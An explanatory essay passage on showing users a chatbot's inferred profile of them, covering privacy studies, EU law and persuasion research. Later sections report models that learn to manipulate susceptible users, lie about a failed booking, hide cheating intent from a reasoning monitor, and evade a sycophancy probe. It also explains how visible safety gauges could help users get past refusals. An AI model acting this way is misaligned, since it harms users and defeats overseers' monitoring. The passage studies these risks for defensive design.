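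Reading the user model is harder in an agent too. After an hour of work, most of the text in the network's context may come from files, web pages and other programs, and only one short request from the user. A probe trained on conversations might pick up the age of a blogger whose page the agent had opened, rather than the user's. Long inputs would also need probes designed for them, like those Kramár and colleagues built.

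The best time to show an agent's user model is therefore probably before the agent starts work. If an agent wrongly assumes that its user pays tax in the United States, it could spend three hours preparing the wrong forms. A user who saw "country: United States" beside the request could correct the mistake before the first step.

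## Does the display protect privacy or endanger it?

A display that reads "country: United States" can help an agent's user avoid the wrong tax forms, but it also shows on screen something the user may never have said.

Defenders of the display argue that the chatbot guesses its user's age or income whether or not the display shows the guess, and that people can only dispute a guess they can see. Opponents reply that a probe turns thousands of unlabelled numbers into a label that somebody can store, sell, subpoena or read over the user's shoulder. Others propose stopping the chatbot from making sensitive guesses at all, so that there are none to display or steal.

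### What ordinary text gives away

GPT-4 inferred that someone lived in Melbourne from an online comment that didn't mention the city. The writer had complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on their commute, a manoeuvre that is particularly common there. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a test of nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles. The researchers read each profile and recorded what they could work out about eight attributes, including location, income and relationship status. GPT-4 was given only the comments, and its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5 percent of the time, ranging from 62.5 percent for income to 97.8 percent for sex.

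The labels were themselves inferences by careful human readers, so these figures measure agreement with those readers. The researchers also left out labels they were unsure of, so the test provides little evidence about people whose comments reveal less. It provides better evidence about cost and time. The researchers estimate that a model does the work for 1/100 of the money and in 1/240 of the time that human readers need.

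*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) compares a model's guesses about real chatbot users with what was known about them. The data were complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. After removing messages in which people identified themselves, Zaman and Garimella asked Llama 3.3 70B to guess each person's country, gender and age bracket. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which combine how often a guess is right with the share of each group the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

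| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | Always guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Obvious clues may partly explain the country score. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names, and many Brazilians wrote in Portuguese, which revealed their country.

For 212 of the Indian participants, the researchers also had Google and YouTube histories. The ChatGPT histories produced the best guesses about age, education and voting preference, while searches produced better guesses about gender, religion and income. A chat history therefore seems about as revealing as a search history, which advertisers have long used to profile people.

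Conversations about mental health can reveal more sensitive facts. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, had Claude play 240 users with profiles drawn from a US health survey and told it to treat personal information as private. Another model tried to recover 21 attributes from each conversation. It could infer between 33 and 41 percent of each profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5 percent of the time. All but one of the conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental health attributes, and 45 percent exposed all six. A simulated user has the whole profile in its instructions, so it may give hints that a real person wouldn't. But the researchers found about as much disclosure overall in real counselling transcripts.

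In all these studies, researchers asked a model to profile someone, which doesn't show that a chatbot makes the same guesses while helping with a spreadsheet. The claim that chatbots make such guesses without being asked depends more on the experiments with activations, in which probes and decoders found user attributes and steering them changed the answers. The text studies do show that anyone with access to the conversation could learn much the same things even if the gauge were removed.

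### How people react to seeing the guesses

In Chen and colleagues' study of TalkTuner, seven of the 19 participants said they worried about losing privacy, and three of them mentioned targeted advertising. Five found the chatbot's guesses about them uncomfortable to see. One participant would nevertheless rather have a user model she could see and change than a hidden one. Another worried that the chatbot would come to know far more about them, but added that without the dashboard they would have no way to tell.

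Some of this discomfort may come from surprise. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their chat histories. In the paper's example, a woman asks for help with a sick leave email, and the model infers that she may feel pressure to work while ill. Each participant rated about 12 inferences about themselves, for a total of 215 inferences across the study.

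Participants were more curious than upset, rating their interest at 4.33 out of 5 and their upset at 1.67. Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort averaged 3.17 out of 5 for inferences they found intrusive but not surprising, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. This gives the display's defenders some support, since a profile that is always visible should surprise people less. But only 35 inferences fell into these two groups, and the study lasted one session, so it can't show that people get used to being profiled.

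Comfort depended even more on who received the inference. It averaged 3.75 when the chatbot's provider used an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act on the person's behalf.

The study probably shows people's reactions under favourable conditions. Participants could stop sharing their screens before they saw the inferences, and the researchers collected only the inferences that participants chose to share. A company running a commercial dashboard might not promise the same. The inferences also came from a separate program that read the text, so Monteiro and colleagues can't say whether ChatGPT itself forms them.

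### Wrong readings and unwelcome right ones

Errors about gender don't affect everyone equally. The model used by Zaman and Garimella misclassified 165 of 360 women as men, often because they had asked about Linux, software engineering or finance. A woman who writes software might repeatedly see "male" beside her technical questions. One man who tried TalkTuner imagined someone whose friends mock him by calling him female, and whose chatbot then "reinforces this".

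People who don't fit the categories have a further problem. Chen and colleagues dropped their non-binary category partly because of confusion between non-binary identity and sexual orientation in the synthetic conversations. If they had kept it, the gauge labelled "gender" might have displayed a guess about the user's sexual orientation.

A chatbot's guess about a user's social class can hurt more when it is right. Someone who has avoided mentioning money may not want to see "low" beside a request for holiday ideas, and there is no error to correct. They could set the gauge to "high", but then the chatbot might plan a holiday they can't afford.

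In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, 22 of the 215 inferences made people uncomfortable because they were wrong, and 15 did so although they were accurate. One of the accurate ones drew on legal records to infer something about a participant's gender identity. Participants wanted the wrong inferences corrected. They wanted to limit who could use the accurate but unwelcome ones, and some wanted inferences to expire when the task was over. TalkTuner's controls let users change a reading, but not stop the chatbot from sharing it.

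### What a probe adds to the record

LLaMa2Chat-13B computes 5,120 activations in each of 40 layers for every token. At two bytes per activation, a conversation of 1,000 tokens would produce about 400 megabytes, so a provider has little reason to keep all the activations. But TalkTuner's four readings of a user would fit in about 50 bytes. Readings for ten million users would take up half a gigabyte, which fits easily on a phone.

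A list of labels is also easy to search. One database query can find every user the chatbot has labeled as poor, whereas without labels somebody has to run a model over every conversation. *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, an essay on gwern.net, proposes splitting a model's activations into readable features, such as a writer's age, sex and home city, and then having the model fill in a structured biography of the writer. The essay, which reports no experiments, also suggests using the same method to protect privacy by finding the comments that revealed the most, so a person could learn what to leave out.

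How much danger the labels add depends on whether the provider keeps the conversations. Chat logs already reach researchers and public datasets, and Zaman and Garimella note that courts have ordered providers to retain some. Anyone who obtains the text can use a model to guess the labels again, so stored labels only save them effort. But if the provider deletes the text after a month and keeps the labels, the labels can still be stolen or subpoenaed, and nobody can check them for errors against the conversations that produced them.

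The display can also expose someone without storing anything. A colleague who glances at a user's laptop can read "socioeconomic status: low" in a second, but would have to read the conversation and think about it to guess that the user is short of money. Deleting or encrypting data doesn't prevent this.

A hidden profile carries its own risk. Staab and colleagues simulated a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out its users' age, sex and place of residence. After each message, it wrote a summary of what it had learned, which only its operator could see. In 224 simulated conversations, its first guesses were right 59.2 percent of the time. A dashboard would warn the people using such a chatbot, but an operator trying to collect this information secretly wouldn't install one.

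### Whether suppression works

If a sensitive guess is dangerous whether shown or hidden, it would be better for the chatbot not to make it. Researchers have tried to prevent such guesses by changing the text, the model's answers and its activations.

Staab and colleagues tested the first of these with a commercial tool that removed names, places, dates, ages and amounts of money from the Reddit comments. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 percent to 55 percent. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell by 41.1 percentage points on the answers the researchers had found easiest to work out, but by only 7.7 points on the hardest. The tool mainly removed what people had said outright, so it could delete "Melbourne" but would probably leave a clue like "hook turn". Removing place names would also make a chatbot less useful, since users can't get directions without naming a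 place.

Models could also refuse to profile people, but in 2023 they seldom did. Google's models refused 10.7 percent of the requests made by Staab and colleagues, Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent, and OpenAI's and Meta's refused none. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) proposes adding a suffix to a person's text to make a model refuse. This might protect public posts from a stranger using a language model. It doesn't help much with a chatbot's own user model, because a network can represent the user as a woman, and that can affect its advice, even if nobody asks it to state the user's gender.

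Some methods change a model's activations to hide or remove personal information. *SALT* (2025) adds a vector to the activations so that the model's written reasoning reveals fewer private details, but it isn't designed to remove those details from the network. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains a second network to remove gender from the representations of BERT, an older language model that isn't a chatbot, while keeping the information needed to predict a person's profession. The paper reports better results than earlier methods. However, the same network can also replace one gender with another, so it could be used to assign an attribute as well as erase it.

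The closest test on chatbots is discouraging. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to steer models towards "no information" about the user and mostly failed.

There is also reason to expect suppression to be incomplete. Suppose an engineer removes everything in the activations that a probe for gender can use. The network still represents the topic of the conversation. If it has learned that people who ask about Linux are usually men, a later layer can guess the user's gender again from the topic. Removing the topic too would prevent this, but the network needs it to answer the question.

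A probe's failure to find gender after suppression would therefore not prove that the suppression had worked. A better test would be to ask the chatbot the same question on behalf of men and women, with the usual clues to gender in the conversation, and compare the answers. Developers would need labelled examples for this, and probably a working probe, so suppression doesn't eliminate the probe that worries opponents of the display. But it does let developers run the probe only on test data instead of on every user.

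Some guesses should also affect the answer, because the right advice about a medicine can depend on the user's age or sex. Suppressing a guess makes more sense when it is irrelevant, such as a guess about religion in a conversation about spreadsheets. Removing only the gauge would hide the guess from the user without suppressing it.

### What European law says about a guess

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Staab and colleagues conclude that all eight attributes they tested fall under it. The definition doesn't require the information to be true or to come from the person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. A reading of "socioeconomic status: low" stored with a user's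 account looks like a similar case.

If so, Article 15 gives the user a right to a copy of the reading and to know what the provider uses it for and who receives it. Zaman and Garimella, citing the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, write that European law offers virtually no protection against inferred data. After *Nowak*, that seems too strong as a claim about access. But in an earlier case, *YS* (2014), the Court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. The right of access also doesn't require a company's inferences to be reasonable.

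Raw activations are harder to classify. One reason to treat them as personal data is that the provider can link them to an account while a user is logged in, and a decoder may be able to turn them into statements about that user. But nobody has read them, and the computer discards them within moments. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court held that data in which codes replace names may be personal data for one organisation and not for another, depending on whether each can identify the people concerned. Activations could then be personal data for the provider but not for a researcher who receives them without a link to an account. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data.

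Access rights also apply only to data that a company has. A provider that has never built a probe for income has no income reading to hand over, even if the network represents income and uses it. Building the probe creates a record, which the user then has a right to see.

Article 16 of the GDPR lets people have inaccurate data corrected, but the display may be accurately showing a wrong guess that the network has made about the user. Correcting only the label would hide that guess without changing it, and the chatbot would go on answering as before. A useful correction has to change the answers, through steering or a plain statement in the conversation. It also has to carry over to new conversations, because the network guesses again in each one.

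Article 9 gives stronger protection to data that reveal a person's health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things. A company may process such data only with explicit consent or under a few other exceptions. In 2022 the Court applied the article to inferences, in a case where publishing the name of someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation. TalkTuner's four attributes are not on the list, but Article 9 would probably cover the gauge of presumed politics that Viégas wanted as a warning against sycophancy, and the gauge of ethnicity that participants suggested in Chen and colleagues' study.

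### The profiles that providers already keep

Chatbot companies already keep profiles of their users, the most visible being memory, but none of the familiar ones displays activations. ChatGPT stores facts from earlier conversations as short pieces of text, which users can read and delete. Since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on past conversations that have no entry in these saved memories. Anthropic gave Claude a written memory summary in 2025, which users can read and edit.

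Monteiro and colleagues distinguish this kind of memory from inference. For example, a chatbot might store the fact that the user asked for a sick-leave email and infer that she is under pressure at work. Deleting the memory keeps it out of later conversations, but the network can make the same inference as soon as she mentions her manager again.

In January 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18, using signals such as how long the account has existed and when it is active. Users see much less of this inference than a dashboard would show them. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor gets a restricted chatbot and can lift the restrictions by proving their age, for example with a selfie. That proof can reveal more about the user than the system's guess did. A dashboard can let people correct their age just by stating it because nothing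 else depends on it, but the provider will want proof once the same estimate controls a safety setting.

The people in these studies worry most about advertising. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements in most countries. When OpenAI announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that it would not give conversations to advertisers and that users could switch personalisation off. This addresses part of the worry, but a company can keep conversations private and still use what it infers from them to help advertisers reach particular people. Users who can switch personalisation off also still can't see what the company has inferred about them. According to Monteiro and colleagues, consumer chatbots usually offer a single opt-out, which doesn't let users set a preference such as "remember my hobbies, but don't use my health".

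### Designing for less exposure

The simplest safeguard is to compute the readings while the user is looking and discard them afterwards. Nobody could then steal or search them, although the conversation would remain. But the provider would lose users' corrections, which could show which gauges are wrong, and stored readings, which could reveal that a chatbot treats women or poor people worse. It could instead ask for corrections separately, with consent, and test for unequal treatment with volunteers.

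Making the display opt-in would spare people who don't want to see themselves classified, and consent is easier to defend for anything that Article 9 covers. But several of TalkTuner's participants hadn't known that a chatbot could have a model of them, and people don't switch on a display for something they don't know exists. A short notice that the chatbot may be guessing about the user, with the readings hidden until the user asks for them, would partly solve this. The interface should also make clear that switching the display off doesn't stop the guessing.

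Coarse categories make it harder to single anyone out. TalkTuner has four age groups, two genders, three levels of education and three of socioeconomic status, which makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 combinations. If ten million users were spread evenly among them, about 139,000 people would share each one. Each additional yes-or-no gauge would halve that number, so 17 more would bring it down to about one person. A dashboard with dozens of gauges could therefore identify nearly everybody. Even a category as coarse as "low income" is still unpleasant to read and valuable to an advertiser.

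A dashboard could also show what led to a reading. Participants in the study by Monteiro and colleagues could trace each inference back to their own messages, and they used this to decide whether to correct or restrict it. A linear probe gives only a number, but if the display could point to the sentence that changed that number, a user would know what to rephrase or leave out next time.

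## Who could manipulate whom

A user who can see which sentence changed a gauge can leave that sentence out to protect their privacy, or use the same information to give the chatbot a false picture of themselves. A company could set the chatbot's model of a user without telling anyone, and training could produce a chatbot that uses this model to win approval its answers don't deserve. The dashboard could also mislead the people who rely on it.

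A chatbot can tailor an answer to a user without manipulating them, as a good doctor does with every patient. Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that tailoring is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. Most 53-year-olds would endorse exercise advice meant for people in their fifties, but hardly anyone would endorse a chatbot assuming they were poor and therefore telling them there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

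### Chatbots that learn whom to flatter

Sycophancy depends on a guess about what the user wants to hear. Training can reward such guesses because developers train chatbots to produce answers that people rate highly. An accurate guess about the rater helps a chatbot give useful answers, but Choi and colleagues point out that it also helps the chatbot earn high ratings dishonestly, for example by giving a wrong answer to someone who is unlikely to check it.

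The effects can reach people outside the conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people less willing to act for the other person's benefit.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training a chatbot on approval could lead it to single out susceptible people. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training.

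The researchers then let only 2 percent of the users reward encouragement. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other descriptions implied independence. The model learned to encourage the 2 percent and kept giving everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

This kind of targeting is hard to find. If a chatbot behaved badly in every conversation with 2 percent of its users, an auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none of the bad ones (0.98⁵⁰). The targeting model also scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved these scores but hardly changed the harmful behaviour.

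The users in this study were language models, and the researchers concede that some of their settings were unrealistic. A partly similar case involved real users in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered people. The company believed that several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI didn't report that the model had singled out susceptible users.

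Williams and colleagues didn't examine activations, so we can only guess what a dashboard would have shown. TalkTuner's gauges probably wouldn't have helped much, because the model was responding to signs of dependence, not to the age, gender, education or income they display. A sycophancy gauge might have given a high reading for the 2 percent if it could tell flattery from honest agreement. But these users trusted the chatbot most and liked being encouraged, so they were probably the least likely to heed a warning.

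A gauge of the chatbot's intentions could even have falsely reassured users. When the researchers had a trained model reason in writing before it answered, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside a network, but a gauge for "trying to help" could also show harmful advice as an attempt to help.

An auditor would have had a better chance than a user of detecting the manipulation. Williams and colleagues gave the trained model nearly identical conversations that differed only in the user's character, and its advice changed from sensible to harmful. An auditor could run the same comparison and also examine the activations for whatever the network used to distinguish the users.

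### What an operator could do with the same controls

TalkTuner lets users change the chatbot's model of them and get a new answer. The operator, the company that runs the chatbot, could make the same change without showing users the control. A travel agency that earned more from connecting flights could set the chatbot's model of every customer to low socioeconomic status. The chatbot might then deny that direct flights existed, as LLaMa2Chat-13B did in the Hawaii example.

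The agency could also write an instruction in the system prompt, but anyone who obtained the prompt could read the instruction. A steering vector is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell what it does without testing it.

An operator could also read the user model without changing it. An insurance chatbot could use one pitch for customers it represented as anxious and another for those it represented as short of time. This would go further than the advertising profiles companies already keep, because the pitch could change during a conversation.

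How much an operator would gain depends on how much more persuasive tailoring makes a chatbot. Researchers have tested this by giving models information about people in text or by training models on that information. The experiments below didn't steer a user model inside the network, so they are only indirect evidence about hidden controls.

### How much tailoring adds to persuasion

Early results suggested that tailoring messages to the person mattered a lot. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reported that ChatGPT could write effective messages matched to people's psychological traits in marketing, politics and health. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) studied debates in which GPT-4 sometimes had personal information about its opponent. When it did, the odds that the opponent would agree more afterward were 81.2 percent higher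 than in debates between two humans.

That figure combines the effect of tailoring with the effect of debating a machine. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal information isolates the effect of tailoring. The paper originally reported this difference as significant (p = 0.04), but in their *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported an error in the calculation. The corrected estimate is that tailoring raised the odds by 48.7 percent (p = 0.07), with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent, so tailoring may have had no effect or may have more than doubled the odds.

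According to *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), Lin and colleagues analysed three experiments on political persuasion and found that tailoring was the most effective strategy. Those experiments also lacked a group that received untailored answers. When the researchers added one in a fourth experiment, they found no significant difference between tailored and untailored answers.

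The largest study found that tailoring a chatbot's replies to the user made them slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. The researchers gave some models the person's opinion and reasons in the prompt. They trained others on such information together with nine facts such as age, gender and party, or used that information to choose the most persuasive of several replies. On average, tailoring moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

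Other methods worked better than tailoring. Conversations in which the model was told only to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.34 points, and telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence added another 2.29. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a shift of about 0.30 points, so tailoring had roughly the same effect as one and a half extra claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also attributes AI's advantage to how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

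Tailoring can also backfire. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside the money that experts recommended to cover the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant then argued against the experts, sometimes with analogies from the participant's work or hobbies. With a neutral tone, the tailored assistant reduced confidence in the experts by about 7 points less than the untailored one on a 100-point scale. With a warm tone, it reduced confidence about as much as the plain assistant. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it, so tailoring made no detectable difference to the decision.

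But this assistant told participants it was basing its explanation on their background, which may have made them suspicious. An operator who wanted to manipulate someone would not disclose this.

A wrong guess about a user can make a message less persuasive than no guess. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested charity appeals tailored to age, gender, politics and religiosity. Tailoring didn't significantly increase donations over generic appeals in their first experiment, and increased them slightly in the second (by 0.12 standard deviations). In both experiments, people found appeals that GPT-4.5 had tailored to the wrong profile less persuasive than its generic ones. A user who corrects a dashboard's wrong guess about them may therefore also make the operator's next sales pitch more effective.

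The strongest recent result comes from a very small study of signals that people can't easily control. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. In half the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, on a 7-point scale, when it had the measurements. Over the whole study, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without them.

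One chatbot had both the measurements and an instruction to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, while the other had neither. In a preliminary test, the instruction rarely produced visible adaptation without the measurements, but the main experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the measurements.

After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the study found no evidence that their opinions moved any less. Disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could have affected the ratings. The sample of 24 people was also too small to rule out a real reduction in influence. Still, a dashboard could make people feel less persuaded without protecting them.

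Hackenburg and colleagues give the best estimate of the average effect of tailoring, but the average can be small even if the effect on a few people is large. If tailoring moved 2 percent of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what they found. Nothing in their results shows that this happened, but training on approval produced this pattern in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. A small average is therefore only weak evidence that tailoring has little effect on the most susceptible users.

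Studies of single conversations may also miss effects that build up over time. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated contact did more than tailoring to change how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed, although people with tailored chatbots did differ in how they shared information and sought advice. Evidence on personalisation is still thin. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly used it.

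For most people, a display of the chatbot's model of them would not show most of what makes it persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Someone arguing with a chatbot about politics would probably gain more from help checking its claims than from seeing its estimate of their age.

### What the European ban covers

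Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and significant harm is likely. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

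A lender that steered its chatbot to frighten pensioners into ruinous loans would probably break both rules. The travel agency that hid direct flights probably wouldn't, because a longer journey is unlikely to count as significant harm. Consumer law against misleading customers would fit that case better. The Act's preamble says that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so tailoring a sales pitch to a user model isn't automatically illegal.

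The bans apply to a system's effects as well as its purpose, and according to the preamble, a provider need not have intended the harm. A company whose chatbot learned to target susceptible people might therefore be liable even if nobody planned it. But the second ban's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include gullibility, so a regulator would probably have to rely on the first ban.

Proving a breach would be difficult if the manipulation took place in the activations. A record of every change an operator made to the chatbot's model of the user would help. It needn't include the readings, which are safer to discard.

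### How a truthful gauge can mislead

The operator of a dashboard decides which readings people see. A shop's chatbot could correctly display a customer's age and country while hiding a reading for "likely to buy on impulse". The customer would see nothing false, and might trust the chatbot more because it seemed open. In one study, people who had seen a display did trust the chatbot more, though the evidence was weak. The operator could also set the threshold for a warning so high that the warning almost never appeared.

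A regulator or an independent body could choose the gauges instead. Outside developers could also build their own if providers released data on the model's internal state, as Viégas and Wattenberg proposed. But the developers would still have to trust that the data came from the model writing the answers.

Even an honest operator can spoil a gauge by training a model to score well on it. Suppose flattery in a chatbot's answers is the sum of two activations,

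flattery = a₁ + a₂,

and each activation can range from 0 to 6. A sycophancy gauge reads only a₁, because the two rose and fell together in the examples that researchers used to build it. At first both activations are 3, so the gauge reads 3 and the flattery is 6.

The company now trains the chatbot on users' approval, which rises with flattery, and subtracts a penalty of twice the gauge reading:

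reward = (a₁ + a₂) − 2a₁ = a₂ − a₁.

| Chatbot | a₁ | a₂ | Gauge | Flattery | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The honest chatbot gets no more reward than the original one, so training doesn't favor it. The highest reward goes to a chatbot that flatters as much as before while the gauge reads zero. Dropping the reward for approval would help only partly, because the company could then bring the gauge to zero by reducing a₁ alone, which would leave half the flattery in place.

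Something similar has happened with checks on a model's text. In one experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to claim that it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed, because users gave it bad ratings for admitting the error. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat on coding tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

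These checks examine text, not activations, so they don't show how easily a network can learn to avoid a probe. A company might also create the problem without training on the gauge. If it trained 20 versions of a chatbot and released the one with the lowest sycophancy reading, that version might flatter less, or the gauge might underestimate its sycophancy.

The company can keep the gauge out of training and out of the choice between versions, as Amodei advises for safety scans. It can also build a new gauge after each round of training. In the example, new examples of flattery would differ in a₂, so a new probe would detect it. The best check is for testers to ask the same political question as a conservative and as a liberal. If they get opposite answers, the chatbot is still sycophantic, even if the gauge shows otherwise.

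### Users who exploit the readings

Viégas and Wattenberg compared the temptation to misuse a gauge to the way a speedometer can tempt a driver to speed. The comparison understates the danger of some gauges, because a speedometer doesn't help the car go faster, whereas a reading of how close a chatbot is to misbehaving could help someone make it misbehave. A thief trying to open a four-digit combination lock may need 10,000 attempts if he learns only whether it has opened, but ten are enough if the lock also shows which digits are right. A chatbot's refusal, like a lock that stays shut, reveals little about how close the request came to succeeding, while a gauge that moves after each attempt reveals much more.

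This affects safety readings most, which Viégas and Wattenberg wanted to make the most prominent. A provider could compromise by showing users a warning light and keeping the exact number for its own staff. It could also stop the conversation when the light came on, so that nobody could keep adjusting a request while watching the result. None of this would matter much for open-weight models, because anyone with the skill and the hardware can already read their activations.

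The speedometer reply is good enough for most gauges. Someone who learns that the chatbot has switched from fact to fiction, or has classed them as a Londoner, gains little power to do harm.

The risk of showing users their estimated age is harder to judge, because it depends on what the estimate controls. A teenager can claim to be 35 without a dashboard, but they can't easily tell whether the claim has worked. With an age gauge, they could keep changing their story until it read "adult". If the estimate only affected the style of the answers, they would get explanations written for an adult, which would do no harm. If it also unlocked adult content, the gauge would help them practise getting past the restriction. A provider that uses an age estimate as a safeguard should therefore keep that estimate separate from the gauge on the screen.

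The same applies to any trust that depends on who the user seems to be. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, for example, Claude was less suspicious of Amanda Askell than of ordinary users. A gauge of how much the chatbot trusted its user would show an impostor whether the impersonation had worked. Removing that difference in treatment would be safer than displaying it.

### Telling a chatbot its own readings

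Viégas and Wattenberg also considered a chatbot that was trying to harm people. A dashboard would give the user an advantage, because the user would know something about the chatbot's internal state that the chatbot itself might not be able to use. But they worried that the chatbot could learn to fool the method that reads its state, or trick the user into describing the readings. They tentatively suggested addressing the second problem with a social norm, for example against "telling a robot its own emotions".

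The norm conflicts with how people would use a dashboard. Someone who sees "child" on it will want to type "I'm forty", and someone who sees the sycophancy light come on will want to write "stop flattering me". Neither message mentions the dashboard, but both reveal something about what it showed. A user who follows the norm strictly can hardly act on the readings in conversation.

TalkTuner's controls offer a way to avoid this, because a user can set the age to "adult" with a button instead of sending a message that describes the reading. If the button works, it reveals less to the model than a message would. It may still reveal something, since Lindsey's experiments suggest that some models can occasionally detect a concept that researchers have inserted.

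It is also unclear how much harm one disclosure would do. A user who mentions a reading can affect only later answers in the same conversation. The danger would be greater if the provider trained the next model on thousands of conversations in which people quoted their gauges and complained about them, because that would be another way of training against the gauge.

A norm for users is a poor defence against this, because some people will paste in a screenshot out of curiosity and the chatbot can ask for one. The provider can do more, by removing quoted readings from training data and keeping the dashboard out of the text and images that the model receives. The second precaution matters most for agents that operate a user's computer, because an agent that can see the whole screen could read the dashboard without anyone sharing it.
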